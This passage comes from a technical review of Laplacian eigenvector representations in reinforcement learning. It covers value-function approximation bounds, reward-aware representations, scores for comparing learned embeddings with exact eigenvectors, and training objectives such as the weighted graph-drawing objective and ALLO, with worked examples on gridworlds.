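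Keeping only the smoothest eigenvectors may even help here, because it discards many of the jagged ones that carry local information. Wang and colleagues treat the omission as an approximation error and bound it by a constant times the sum of 1/λ over the omitted eigenvectors. In their experiments, performance improved as d rose from 2 and levelled off by 10.

### Value functions

Mahadevan and Maggioni used their two-room grid to test how many eigenvectors an agent needs in place of a full table of values. The agent earned 100 points for reaching a far corner, and each move failed one time in ten. With about 20 eigenvectors per action, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy. With 25, its performance closely matched that of an agent that stored a separate value for every state, and using 35 improved it only marginally. Twenty is more than a third of the grid's 57 accessible states, so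 the reduction was modest in an environment this small.

A few smooth eigenvectors can also fail completely. Petrik pointed this out in 2007 with a reward function orthogonal to all the eigenvectors kept, which Mahadevan and Maggioni called "somewhat pathological". They left open the empirical question of whether such rewards arise naturally. An ordinary task can produce something close, such as the corridor with a reward of 1 at each end. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 5.5, but the best approximation from u1 and u2 is 5 everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to move in either direction. Adding u3 makes the approximation exact.

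Giorgi and colleagues bound the error for any reward. They drop the discount factor and define a state's value v as the total reward the agent can expect from there in excess of its long-run average. Write r̄ for the reward minus its average, and ‖·‖ for the root-mean-square size of a function, weighted by the time the agent spends in each state. If k learned vectors approximate v as well as they can, then

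error ≤ ‖r̄‖/√(λ₂λₖ₊₁) + ‖v‖√(2ε/(λₖ₊₁ − λₖ))

The part with λ₂ is the truncation error, which remains even if the k eigenvectors are exact. It shrinks as k grows, because the smallest omitted eigenvalue λₖ₊₁ rises, and it grows in poorly connected environments, where λ₂ is small. For the corridor with a reward in state 4, keeping u1 and u2 gives a bound of 0.80 and an actual error of 0.26, while v has size 1.15. Adding u3 cuts the actual error to 0.08 but the bound only to 0.61. Since no eigenvalue of this Laplacian exceeds 2, the bound cannot fall below ‖r̄‖/√(2λ₂), however many eigenvectors one keeps.

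When P is symmetric, a shorter argument gives a tighter bound. Solving for v divides the component of r̄ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, and every omitted eigenvalue is at least λₖ₊₁. The truncation error is therefore at most ‖r̄‖/λₖ₊₁, which does not depend on λ₂ and equals 0.43 in the corridor with two eigenvectors. Giorgi and colleagues' bound is useful mainly because it also covers policies for which P is asymmetric.

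The part with ε is the estimation error, which comes from imperfect training. It is the previous section's bound on the learned subspace multiplied by ‖v‖, where ε is again the excess ripple. In the open 15 × 16 room with three eigenvectors, the gap is 0.0096. To keep this part below a tenth of ‖v‖, the network has to bring the ripple within 0.00005, or about a quarter of one percent, of its minimum of 0.0205.

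Giorgi and colleagues then tested the effect of connectivity in grids of 15 × 15 cells. They removed between 1 and 50 links at random without splitting the grid, approximated the value function with 20 eigenvectors, and averaged the results over five random seeds. As they removed more links, λ₂ fell and the approximation error grew, with both exact and learned eigenvectors.

The result fits their bound but does not isolate λ₂ as the cause. Removing a link from a symmetric graph can only lower its eigenvalues or leave them unchanged, so λ₂₁, the smallest omitted eigenvalue, may also have fallen. The value function also tends to grow as trips get longer, and Giorgi and colleagues report absolute errors, so some of the increase in error may reflect larger values.

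### Fine detail and direction

A small set of smooth eigenvectors describes where the agent will be in the long run much better than where it will be next. In *Shift Before You Learn*, Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025) make this precise for the successor measure, the SR over state-action pairs. They prove that none of its singular values (for a symmetric matrix, the absolute values of its eigenvalues) is below 1/(1 + γ), so a short list of vectors always leaves out a substantial part of the measure. With γ = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.53, and the corridor's smallest singular value is 0.61.

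The omitted part concerns the next few steps. If the matrix leaves out visits during the first k steps, each of its eigenvalues is multiplied by λᵏ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of P. In the corridor, skipping two steps leaves eigenvalues of 1.38 for u2, 0 for u3 and 0.31 for u4. For an environment of four rooms in a ring, Dubail and colleagues prove that four vectors approximate the transition probabilities as closely as desired once the agent has had time to mix within its room. Those four vectors can be used to predict which room the agent is likely to be in, but not to guide it to a particular cell.

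In their experiments in a maze with 104 states, agents restricted to a low-rank approximation of the matrix reached their goals more often when the matrix skipped some initial steps, even when the exact matrix was available. The benefit was particularly clear when getting within two steps of the goal counted as success. When the agents had to learn the matrix from data, skipping too many steps hurt their performance because distant events are harder to estimate.

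Symmetrisation also removes the direction of one-way moves, as in the clockwise ring. Even when P is symmetric, distances do not separate the trip out from the trip back. Going from state 1 to state 2 of the corridor takes 2 steps and returning takes 6, but the scaled distance gives only their sum. Wang and colleagues note that most Atari games contain moves the player cannot undo, and that their method is difficult to extend to such environments because the representation has no obvious definition there and the eigenvalues may be complex.

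### Reward

The Laplacian is the same whether a cell contains a prize, a trap or nothing. This makes its eigenvectors reusable across tasks, but they cannot tell an agent that the short way to the goal is expensive. The default representation (DR), which Piray and Daw introduced in a 2021 neuroscience paper, includes this information. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

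Z = (diag(exp(−r/τ)) − P)⁻¹

The vector r lists the rewards, which must be negative except in states where an episode ends, and τ controls how strongly they count. P describes a default policy, such as random wandering, and in the underlying theory the agent incurs a penalty for departing from it.

Both the SR and the DR add up all the paths from one state to another, weighted by their probabilities. The SR also multiplies each path's weight by γ for every step, while the DR multiplies it by exp(total reward/τ), so a path with lower total reward counts for less than one of the same length with higher total reward.

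If every state has the same negative reward, a path's total reward depends only on its length. For example, if each state in the corridor has a reward of −1 and τ is set so that exp(−1/τ) = 0.9, then Z = (I/0.9 − P)⁻¹, which is 0.9 times the SR with γ = 0.9. The two matrices therefore have the same eigenvectors, as Tse and colleagues prove for any constant negative reward.

Lowering the reward in state 2 to −10 changes the DR's top eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, from a constant vector to (0.21, 0.15, 0.55, 0.79). It is lowest at state 2 and also low at state 1, which the agent can reach from the rest of the corridor only by passing through state 2 and incurring the −10 reward.

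Tse and colleagues use the DR's top eigenvector in gridworlds where an ordinary step gives a reward of −1 and some tiles give −20. Episodes end when the random walk reaches a goal, so the SR's top eigenvector is no longer constant either. It reflects the number of steps between states. An agent that follows it takes the shortest route, which crosses the −20 tiles, while an agent that follows the DR's top eigenvector goes around them.

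Tse and Machado (2026), in *DROGO*, explain the link to the Laplacian. With a symmetrised P, the top eigenvector is the unit-length function u that minimises

uᵀ(I − P)u + Σ exp(−r(s)/τ)u(s)²

The expression before the plus sign is the familiar ripple. The sum after it penalises large entries at states with low rewards, which pushes those entries towards zero. Some become so small that a slight training error would turn them negative, so Tse and Machado train their network to output the logarithm of the eigenvector. In four gridworlds, its output reached a cosine similarity close to 1 with the logarithm of the exact answer, whether the network received state labels, coordinates or pixels. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is a weak test here, because the logarithms of a positive unit vector's entries are all negative, and any two all-negative vectors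 point in broadly similar directions.

The DR is less flexible than the SR because an agent can reuse it after rewards change only if the changes are at states where episodes end. As a ground truth, the DR describes an environment together with a task. An agent that has learned to avoid costly states might match the DR's eigenvectors better than the Laplacian's, so a poor match with the Laplacian alone does not prove that the agent failed to learn the layout.

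## Measuring agreement between a learned embedding and the exact eigenvectors

A researcher who has computed the exact eigenvectors can compare them with what a network has learned. Suppose the environment has n states and the network has m outputs. Feeding in every state gives a table F with n rows and m columns, called an embedding of the states. Each column fᵢ is a function over the states, as an eigenvector is. The d exact eigenvectors form a second table, U, with n rows and d columns. A score reduces the two tables to one number, and the choice of score matters because the same pair of tables can get the worst possible result on one score and a perfect result on another.

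### One eigenvector at a time

In their 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues compare each output with the eigenvector of the same number. They call the score SimGT:

SimGT = (1/d) Σᵢ |Σₛ fᵢ(s)uᵢ(s)|

The inner sum is the cosine similarity of fᵢ and uᵢ if both have length 1, so the outputs need to be rescaled first. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so the score uses the absolute value. A score of 1 means every rescaled output equals its eigenvector up to sign. Gomez and colleagues also report an average of cosines.

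SimGT drops sharply when a network mixes or reorders the right eigenvectors. Suppose a network outputs the corridor's u2 and u3 rotated by 45 degrees, as (u2 + u3)/√2 and (u3 − u2)/√2. Each output has a cosine of 0.71 with its target, so SimGT is 0.71, although the two outputs span exactly the right subspace. If the network outputs the exact eigenvectors in the wrong order, u3 first and u2 second, SimGT is 0.

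With more eigenvectors, a rotation can cost much more. If a network finds the correct d-dimensional subspace but rotates it at random, its expected score is

Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d + 1)/2)) ≈ √(2/(πd))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For d = 10 this gives 0.26. The same formula with n in place of d gives the expected score of an embedding that is entirely random, which is 0.04 for 400 states.

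Wang and colleagues compared their networks with ones trained by the older method of Wu and colleagues, whose objective any rotation of the eigenvectors satisfies equally well. The older method's SimGT scores were between 0.22 and 0.31 in six settings, with d = 10 and three runs each. Random rotations would average 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for a mean of three runs. Random embeddings would score only 0.05 and 0.06 in the two gridworlds, which have 271 and 161 states. The older method's networks therefore seem to have found roughly the right subspace but mixed its eigenvectors arbitrarily, though SimGT alone cannot prove this.

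Wang and colleagues use a similar formula, SimRUN, to compare two training runs, l and m:

SimRUN(l, m) = (1/d) Σᵢ |Σₛ fᵢˡ(s)fᵢᵐ(s)|

They write that a larger value means the runs are less consistent, but under the formula it means they are more consistent. Identical runs score 1, and two independent random rotations of the same ten-dimensional subspace score 0.26 on average. SimRUN doesn't need the exact eigenvectors, so it also works in large environments. However, two runs can agree and both be wrong. Gomez and colleagues found that some of their networks collapsed to a constant output when trained on pixels. Two runs that had both collapsed this way would have a SimRUN of 1.

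### The subspace as a whole

Wu and colleagues test whether a network has found the right subspace, regardless of rotation. They first replace the outputs with orthonormal functions h₁ to h_d that span the same subspace. They then add up the ripple of these functions:

G = Σₖ hₖᵀLhₖ

Without the first step, a network could reduce its ripple to zero by outputting zero everywhere. The score is the gap between G and its minimum, which is the sum of the d smallest eigenvalues. In the corridor with d = 2, the minimum is 0 + 0.293 = 0.293. A network that learns u1 and u3 instead of u1 and u2 has G = 1, a gap of 0.71.

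The gap depends on the eigenvalues of the eigenvectors that the network wrongly includes in its output. In the open 15 × 16 room, u2 and u3 have nearly equal eigenvalues, so a network with d = 2 that learns u3 instead of u2 has a gap of only 0.0013. If the network learns u2 but the most jagged eigenvector makes up 1% of its output's squared length, the output's cosine with u2 is still 0.995, but the gap is 0.020, about 15 times as large. The gap therefore penalizes jagged noise much more than confusion between smooth eigenvectors. Its scale also varies between environments. A gap of 0.020 would be small in the corridor, but in this room it is about twice the minimum of 0.0096.

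A researcher can estimate G from experience alone. If both G and the lengths of the functions weight states by how often the agent visits them, G is half the average squared change in the outputs over one step. The researcher can therefore rank two embeddings of a large environment without knowing the eigenvectors, but cannot tell how far either is from the minimum.

Principal angles compare two subspaces without using L. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one between directions perpendicular to all those already chosen. If H is the matrix with columns h₁ to h_d, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of UᵀH.

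Le Lan, Greaves and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithm for Learning Principal Subspaces*, combine the angles into a normalised subspace distance:

distance = 1 − (1/d) Tr(UUᵀP) = (1/d) Σᵢ sin²θᵢ

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and P = F(FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀ projects any function onto the span of the network's outputs. If some outputs are linearly dependent, a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse. The distance is 0 if the outputs are any rotation of the exact eigenvectors, and 1 if the two subspaces are perpendicular.

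Because the distance is an average, it can be small even when the embedding misses one eigenvector completely. If a network captures nine of ten eigenvectors exactly and misses the other completely, the distance is only 0.1, although the largest principal angle is 90 degrees. The distance is the same whether the missing eigenvector is u2, which may separate two rooms, or u10. Reporting the largest angle as well shows that an eigenvector is missing, but not which one.

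Wang and colleagues ran a related check on their own networks, measuring the angle between each learned vector and its projection onto the span of the exact eigenvectors. The angle stayed close to zero throughout training.

Le Lan and colleagues use their distance with a different target, the singular vectors of the successor measure. Their environment, Puddle World, is a continuous square with puddles that slow the agent down, which makes the measure asymmetric. They estimated the target by simulation, with 1,000 runs from each cell of a 100 × 100 grid, so even a perfect network could differ slightly from the estimate.

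### Fitting before comparing

Other scores first look for the best way to transform one table into the other. Procrustes analysis allows only a rotation (including reflections). If the singular values of UᵀF are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the similarity after the best rotation is

Procrustes similarity = Σᵢ σᵢ / (‖U‖‖F‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. If the network's outputs are orthonormal, this is just the average cosine of the principal angles. If they are not, the similarity also falls when some outputs are too large relative to others.

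Ryu, Zhou and Wornell (2025), in *Revisiting Orbital Minimization Method for Neural Operator Decomposition*, studied a quantum mechanics problem in which many eigenvalues are repeated. They used Procrustes alignment to rotate the learned functions to fit the known solutions before comparing the two visually. Rotating eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue corrects only for the arbitrary choice of basis among them. A rotation across all the eigenvectors would also hide any mixing of eigenvectors with different eigenvalues.

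Linear regression allows any weighted sum of the outputs. For each eigenvector, it finds the weights w and the constant c that best predict uᵢ, and reports the share of variance explained:

R²ᵢ = 1 − ‖uᵢ − Fw − c‖²/‖uᵢ − ūᵢ‖²

where ūᵢ is the mean of uᵢ. If the outputs and eigenvectors all have mean zero, the average R² over the d eigenvectors is exactly 1 minus the normalised subspace distance. Regression therefore splits the distance into its parts and shows which eigenvectors are missing.

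Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular score for comparing layers of neural networks. After subtracting the mean of every column, its linear version is

CKA = ‖UᵀF‖² / (‖UᵀU‖‖FᵀF‖)

CKA measures whether the two tables agree on which states are similar. It does not change under rotation, and if the outputs are orthonormal, it equals 1 minus the subspace distance. Otherwise, the outputs with the largest variance dominate it. Suppose a network outputs ten informative eigenvectors exactly, except that one is ten times too large. Regression can recover all ten perfectly, yet CKA is only 0.34. A low CKA is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks some of the eigenvectors.

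The table compares the scores for four embeddings of the corridor, with u2 and u3 as the target. SimGT uses outputs rescaled to length 1.

| Network's two outputs | SimGT | Gap in G | Subspace distance | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u2 and u3, rotated by 45° | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u3 and u2, in the wrong order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u2/√λ₂ and u3/√λ₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
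| u2 and u4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third row uses the commute-time scaling from the previous section. Only Procrustes and CKA distinguish it from the unscaled eigenvectors. A researcher testing whether a network has learned commute-time distances would use the scaled eigenvectors as the target, and the third row would then score 1 on both measures.

When a measure allows fitting, high scores are easier to reach as the network gets wider. A hidden layer often has hundreds of outputs, which may exceed the number of states in a small environment. The next table shows approximate chance scores for 400 states and ten informative eigenvectors.

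| Embedding | SimGT | Subspace distance | Average R² | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right subspace, random rotation | 0.26 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 random outputs | 0.04 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| 256 random outputs | – | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The outputs of m random units, measured over n states, explain about m/n of any eigenvector. With 400 states, a layer of 256 random units therefore appears to contain 64% of each eigenvector, and a layer of 400 or more fits each one perfectly. CKA is less vulnerable to this effect when the target has only ten columns, but not when both tables have many columns. Two unrelated random layers of 512 units, compared over 400 states, have a CKA of about 0.56.

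The usual remedy for overfitting in regression is to fit the weights on some states and test them on others, where random outputs explain none of the variance. In a gridworld, holding out a whole area is better than holding out scattered cells, because a smooth function is easy to interpolate at a cell whose neighbours are all in the training set. Even a held-out test needs a simple baseline, since position along the corridor alone explains 99.5% of the variance in u2.

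### Eigenvalues

Some methods estimate the eigenvalues as well as the eigenvectors. Gomez and colleagues score these estimates by their relative error:

relative error = |λ̂ᵢ − λᵢ|/λᵢ

where λ̂ᵢ is the estimate. They start from the second eigenvalue, because the first is zero and the error would be undefined.

Accurate eigenvectors do not guarantee accurate eigenvalues. In the maze GridMaze-17, the learned eigenvectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.9994 with the exact ones, but the fifth eigenvalue was estimated as 0.0368 instead of 0.0448, an error of 18%. The learning method stores its eigenvalue estimates separately from the network's outputs, so either the eigenvalues or the eigenvectors can be wrong while the other is accurate.

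When an eigenvalue estimate comes from an output's ripple, a correct estimate is weak evidence on its own that the output matches the eigenvector. In the corridor, the function 0.841u1 + 0.541u3 has unit length and a ripple of 0.293, exactly the eigenvalue of u2, but its cosine with u2 is 0.

Eigenvalue errors matter mainly when an agent uses the eigenvalues to scale distances. If every estimate were 18% too low, all scaled distances would grow by about 10% without changing their order. Uneven errors are worse. In GridMaze-32, a larger maze, the same method estimated the third eigenvalue at 0.0008 instead of 0.0004, which roughly halves that eigenvector's contribution to squared distances. It estimated the eleventh at 0.0126 instead of 0.0148, which raises that eigenvector's contribution by 17%. The smoothest eigenvectors describe the longest routes through the maze, so distances between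 far-apart places would be distorted most.

### Choices that change a score

Two laboratories can use the same formula on the same network and still get different numbers. One reason is the weight they give to each state. SimGT as printed counts all states equally, while Wu and colleagues define lengths and angles with each state weighted by its share φ(s) of the agent's time:

⟨f, u⟩ = Σₛ φ(s)f(s)u(s)

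The weighted and unweighted cosines agree for an even random walk on a symmetric graph. They differ widely in the right-leaning corridor, where the agent spends about three quarters of its time in state 4 and very little in state 1. For example, a network that outputs a constant has learned nothing about the second eigenvector in Giorgi and colleagues' form, but its cosine with that eigenvector is 0 when weighted and 0.66 when unweighted. The weighted score is the natural one because the eigenvectors in this form are orthogonal only under the weighting.

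Weighting also makes errors count less in states the agent rarely visits. If the network outputs 0 in state 1 and is correct in the other three states, its cosine is 0.42 without weights and 0.73 with them. Someone interested in the map might want that error to count in full.

A second choice is whether to include the constant eigenvector. Wang and colleagues include it in their ten eigenvectors, and Gomez and colleagues and Ryu and colleagues each include it in their eleven. A network can match it without learning anything about the environment. With d = 10, a network that matches the constant eigenvector and randomly rotates the other nine has an expected SimGT of 0.35, which drops to 0.27 if the constant is left out. CKA removes the constant by subtracting the means, and regression removes it by fitting the intercept c.

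The order of the outputs matters only for scores that compare eigenvectors one by one. If order is unimportant, researchers can pair outputs with eigenvectors in whichever way gives the highest total, but this search also raises the score expected by chance, so any baseline should be paired the same way. For example, a random rotation of two eigenvectors scores 0.64 on average in the fixed order and 0.90 after the best pairing.

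Tied eigenvalues need separate treatment. Ryu and colleagues average the cosines but take into account which eigenvalues are tied. One way to do this is to replace an output's cosine with the length of its projection onto the tied subspace. In the square room, a half-wave along the diagonal then scores 1 instead of 0.71. But if two outputs were both that same diagonal wave, each would still score 1, so it is safer to use the subspace distance for each set of tied eigenvalues. Ryu and colleagues report such distances for their quantum problems.

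Near-ties are harder to score, because the score needs a cutoff for how close two eigenvalues must be to count as tied. Ryu and colleagues found that the gridworlds with low cosines had very small eigenvalue gaps, and they warn that a low cosine there does not necessarily mean that learning failed. Results from Gomez and colleagues suggest the same, since their lowest score with coordinates as input, 0.84, came from GridRoomSym-4, which has tied eigenvalues. Ties alone can't explain that low score, because GridRoom-1 has at least three tied pairs and scored 0.99. If the network had rotated each tied pair at random, the expected score on GridRoom-1 would have been at most 0.80, so something in the training or the scoring must have resolved those ties.

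A near-tie between eigenvalues may explain the difference. In GridRoomSym-4, the fifth to eighth eigenvalues all lie between 0.4502 and 0.4512. If the network had learned the other seven eigenvectors exactly, but only the subspace of these four, rotated at random, its expected score would be (7 + 4 × 0.42)/11 = 0.79, which is close enough to 0.84 to make the near-tie a plausible cause. Computing the subspace distance for the four eigenvectors together would show whether it is the cause.

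Finally, a researcher must decide how to handle states the network never saw in training. Wang and colleagues and Gomez and colleagues largely avoid the problem in their gridworlds by starting episodes in random states. In a two-room environment, an agent that always starts in the same place may never find the door to the second room. The exact u2 of the whole environment then mostly separates the visited room from the unvisited one and varies much less within the visited room, so a network that has learned the visited room perfectly would score badly against it. The researcher can recompute the eigenvectors for the visited states alone to test what the network could have learned, or use all the states to test whether it generalises.

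Wang and colleagues cannot score every state in a continuous space, so they use a sample. The score expected by chance depends on the sample size. A random embedding has a SimGT of about 0.8/√N when scored on N states, which is 0.08 for 100 states and 0.025 for 1,000.

### Which score for which question

If an agent will use the eigenvectors separately, each one has to be correct. For example, an eigenoption is a behaviour that increases or decreases the value of a single eigenvector. Following u2 downhill in the corridor leads to state 4. The 45-degree mixture (u2 + u3)/√2 has the values 0.82, −0.16, −0.54 and −0.11, so an agent that follows it downhill stops at state 3. Unlike the subspace distance, SimGT with ties handled detects this error.

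If the agent will learn a weighted sum of the outputs, as when it approximates a value function, a rotation does no harm because the weights can undo it. The subspace distance is then the better score, and R² for each eigenvector is even more informative. The gap in G is useful for checking how well training has minimised the ripple, but it can be tiny even when an eigenvector is completely wrong, as in the 15 × 16 room.

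If the agent uses the embedding to measure distances between states, the right measure of agreement depends on how it computes them. Rotating all the outputs together leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, so Procrustes or CKA is suitable if the agent uses the outputs as they are. If it first divides each output by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue, the outputs must be the individual eigenvectors, because a mixture of eigenvectors with different eigenvalues has no eigenvalue. Both SimGT and the relative eigenvalue error then matter.

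When alignment is emergent, as in a network trained for reward or prediction, there is no reason to expect one hidden unit per eigenvector, so SimGT would be low even if the layer contained all of them. Regression tested on held-out states shows whether the layer contains the eigenvectors, as long as the report also gives the score of an untrained network of the same width. CKA also shows whether they account for much of the layer's variance. A layer can have a high R² and a low CKA if it contains the eigenvectors but most of its activity reflects something else, such as the colour of the walls.

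## Networks trained to reproduce the eigenvectors

The most direct way to score high on these measures is to train a network to do so. L is unavailable for large environments, so the training loss must be computable from individual moves, and the eigenvectors must minimize it. If the trained network matches the exact eigenvectors, then networks of its size can represent them and gradient descent can find them from experience. The match is weak evidence about agents trained for reward, because the network was trained to produce it.

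### Pulling successive states together

Wu and colleagues borrowed their objective from graph drawing, where the aim is to place the nodes of a graph so that connected nodes lie close together. Their network receives a state s and outputs d numbers, f₁(s) to f_d(s). The objective is to minimise

G = ½ E[Σₖ (fₖ(s) − fₖ(s′))²]

where E is the average over the agent's moves from s to s′. This is the total ripple from the previous section. Each recorded move gives an unbiased estimate of it, so the program never needs L. The squared difference is the same in both directions, so the average also symmetrises the transitions automatically.

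A network could bring G down to zero by outputting the same number everywhere, so the outputs also have to be orthonormal. That means E[fⱼ(s)fₖ(s)] should equal δⱼₖ, which is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues turn this requirement into a penalty on the squared error, multiplied by a weight b. One sampled state is not enough to estimate the square of an average, because the average of the squares is larger. They therefore sample two states, s and t, independently and multiply their errors:

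penalty = b E[Σⱼₖ (fⱼ(s)fₖ(s) − δⱼₖ)(fⱼ(t)fₖ(t) − δⱼₖ)]

If f(s) is the list of all d outputs, the sum inside the brackets works out as

(f(s)·f(t))² − ‖f(s)‖² − ‖f(t)‖² + d

The squared product pushes the output vectors for two random states towards a right angle, and the two negative terms keep the vectors from shrinking to zero. Training therefore pulls the vectors for successive states together and pushes those for random pairs apart. Wu and colleagues had also tried a network layer that makes each batch of outputs orthonormal, but numerical errors frequently crashed the program.

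They tested the method in a four-room grid of 152 states against two earlier methods by Machado and colleagues, which decompose a matrix of recorded transitions or of learned successor representations. The network received each state as a label, coordinates or an image. It came closer to the minimum of G than both earlier methods with all three kinds of input, and it did well even with few transitions. The result with labels was surprising because the earlier methods were theoretically justified for exactly that case.

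The objective has two flaws. Rotating the outputs changes neither G nor the penalty, so training fixes only the subspace. The other flaw is that the penalty shortens the outputs. If a single output is a times a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, its loss is λa² + b(a² − 1)², which is lowest at

a² = 1 − λ/(2b)

In the corridor with b = 1, the squared length of u2 is 0.85 instead of 1. With b = 0.1, it is 0, because u2's eigenvalue of 0.293 exceeds 2b. A larger b reduces the shortening but makes the loss harder to minimise. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when b was too large, and that the best value of b rose with the number of outputs.

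### Weights that fix the order

Wang and colleagues removed the freedom to rotate by giving each output's ripple its own weight:

minimise Σᵢ cᵢ⟨fᵢ, Lfᵢ⟩, with c₁ > c₂ > … > c_d > 0

Their usual weights are d, d − 1, and so on down to 1. The effect is easy to see with the corridor's u2 and u3, whose eigenvalues are 0.293 and 1. Without weights, the pair costs 1.29 however one rotates it. With weights of 2 and 1, the correct pair costs 1.59 and the same pair rotated by 45 degrees costs 1.94. In general, rotating two neighbouring eigenvectors by an angle θ adds

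(cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)(λᵢ₊₁ − λᵢ) sin²θ

to the cost. With a tie the extra cost is zero, which is why their uniqueness theorem assumes distinct eigenvalues. With a near-tie it is tiny. In the open 15 × 16 room, a 45-degree mixture of u2 and u3 costs only 0.0007 more than the correct pair.

With the usual weights, the objective is a sum of d graph drawing objectives, one for the first output alone, one for the first two, and so on. The first output has to be the smoothest eigenvector, the first two have to span the two smoothest, and each further objective determines one more output. This argument also removes the theorem's assumption, made by Wang and colleagues, that the outputs already lie in the right subspace. It is enough that the last eigenvalue kept differs from the next one.

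They compared the weighted and unweighted objectives in two gridworlds and two continuous mazes, with ten outputs and three runs each. In the gridworlds, the agent made 100,000 random moves in episodes of 50 steps from random starting points. In the continuous mazes, it made a million moves. The table gives the average SimGT.

| Environment | Input | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridRoom | coordinates | 0.239 | 0.991 |
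| GridRoom | image | 0.310 | 0.985 |
| GridMaze | coordinates | 0.220 | 0.962 |
| GridMaze | image | 0.229 | 0.984 |
| PointRoom | coordinates | 0.239 | 0.963 |
| PointMaze | coordinates | 0.255 | 0.779 |

The unweighted scores are close to the 0.26 expected of a correct but randomly rotated subspace, so the weights seem to have added the missing order rather than improved the subspace. The exact weights mattered little. Three different decreasing sequences scored between 0.95 and 0.97 in GridMaze, and between 0.965 and 0.991 in GridRoom.

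The result on PointMaze is the weakest, but some of the mismatch may come from the target itself, because the agent is a ball of diameter 1 rolling through corridors of width 2, while the finite-difference target describes a diffusing point.

### Recovering the eigenvalues as well

Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes exactly orthonormal outputs, but they train their networks with a penalty. Gomez and colleagues argue that under the penalty, the gradient is still zero at rotations. Their proof shows only that outputs with zero gradient are never exactly orthonormal, which the shortening already implies. Where the gradient of the weighted objective is zero, strictly decreasing weights force all nonzero outputs to be orthogonal to one another, which makes each one a shortened eigenvector. Rotations can still slow training near a tie, where the gradient that removes them is very small.

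Their own objective, the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO), gets rid of both the weights and the shortening. Write eⱼₖ for the error ⟨fⱼ, sg(fₖ)⟩ − δⱼₖ. ALLO is then

max over β, min over f: Σᵢ ⟨fᵢ, Lfᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ Σₖ≤ⱼ (βⱼₖeⱼₖ + b eⱼₖ²)

The operator sg ("stop-gradient") leaves the value of fₖ unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The first output therefore only has to be smooth and have unit length. The second must also be orthogonal to the first, but this constraint does not change the first. The third must be orthogonal to the first two, and so on. The effect is the same as solving d problems one after another, except that the network is trained on all of them at once.

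The numbers βⱼₖ are dual variables, a standard device for enforcing constraints exactly. After each step, the program changes βⱼₖ by a small multiple of eⱼₖ. If the second output is too short, e₂₂ is negative, so β₂₂ falls, which favours a longer output. This continues until the output has unit length. At that point, the ripple's tendency to shrink the output balances the dual variable's tendency to lengthen it, and β₂₂ = −2λ₂. The eigenvalue λ₂ is therefore −β₂₂/2.

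Gomez and colleagues prove that the resting points of this procedure are sets of d eigenvectors in any order, but not rotations of them. They then examine which of these points are stable. If the network has u3 where u2 belongs, a trace of u2 in that output grows at a rate proportional to λ₃ − λ₂ until it replaces u3. In the correct order, every such trace shrinks to zero. Any b above 2 guarantees this, because no eigenvalue of the Laplacian exceeds 2. If two eigenvalues are equal, the rate is zero and the proof does not establish stability, so the theorem excludes repeated eigenvalues.

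They checked the claim by shuffling the outputs at random every 20,000 training steps in 12 grids. Each time, the network sorted them again and became as accurate as before.

### Results on twelve grids

The main comparison used the same 12 grids, from small mazes to a grid of 64 rooms, with 11 outputs and 60 random seeds per method. The networks had three layers of 256 units, took coordinates as input, and learned from a million random moves. Before the comparison, Gomez and colleagues chose b = 2.0 because it gave the weighted objective its best results on three grids. ALLO starts from the same value and increases it during training. The table shows the mean cosine similarity.

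| Grid | ALLO | Weighted objective |
|---|---|---|
| GridMaze-17 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| GridRoom-16 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| GridMaze-19 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| GridRoom-1 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| GridRoom-32 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| GridMaze-26 | 0.998 | 0.933 |
| GridRoom-4 | 0.997 | 0.907 |
| GridRoomSym-4 | 0.841 | 0.833 |
| GridMaze-32 | 0.991 | 0.801 |
| GridRoom-64 | 0.992 | 0.762 |
| GridMaze-9 | 0.999 | 0.376 |
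| GridMaze-7 | 1.000 | 0.296 |

ALLO's advantage is statistically significant in nine grids at a threshold of 0.01. With 60 seeds, however, even a very small difference can be significant. The difference is 0.0006 in GridRoom-1 and exceeds 0.05 in six grids.

The eigenvalue estimates from the same experiment suggest that constant outputs, rather than rotation, caused the weighted objective's two worst scores. Gomez and colleagues estimated each eigenvalue for this objective from how much the output changes per move. In GridMaze-7, nine of the eleven outputs do not change at all, although only the first should be constant. Apart from the first output, those with a true eigenvalue below about 0.5 vary in GridMaze-7, GridMaze-9 and GridRoom-4, and those with a higher one are constant. The share of eigenvectors below this cut-off nearly equals the score.

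| Grid | Eigenvalues below 0.5 | Share of 11 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridMaze-7 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| GridMaze-9 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GridRoom-4 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The shortening formula predicts this when the penalty is too weak. With b = 2.0, the formula gives a cut-off of 4 rather than 0.5, so the code presumably scaled the penalty differently from the printed objective. ALLO's largest gains therefore seem to come from grids where the older method's penalty was too weak, and a stronger one might have removed much of the difference.

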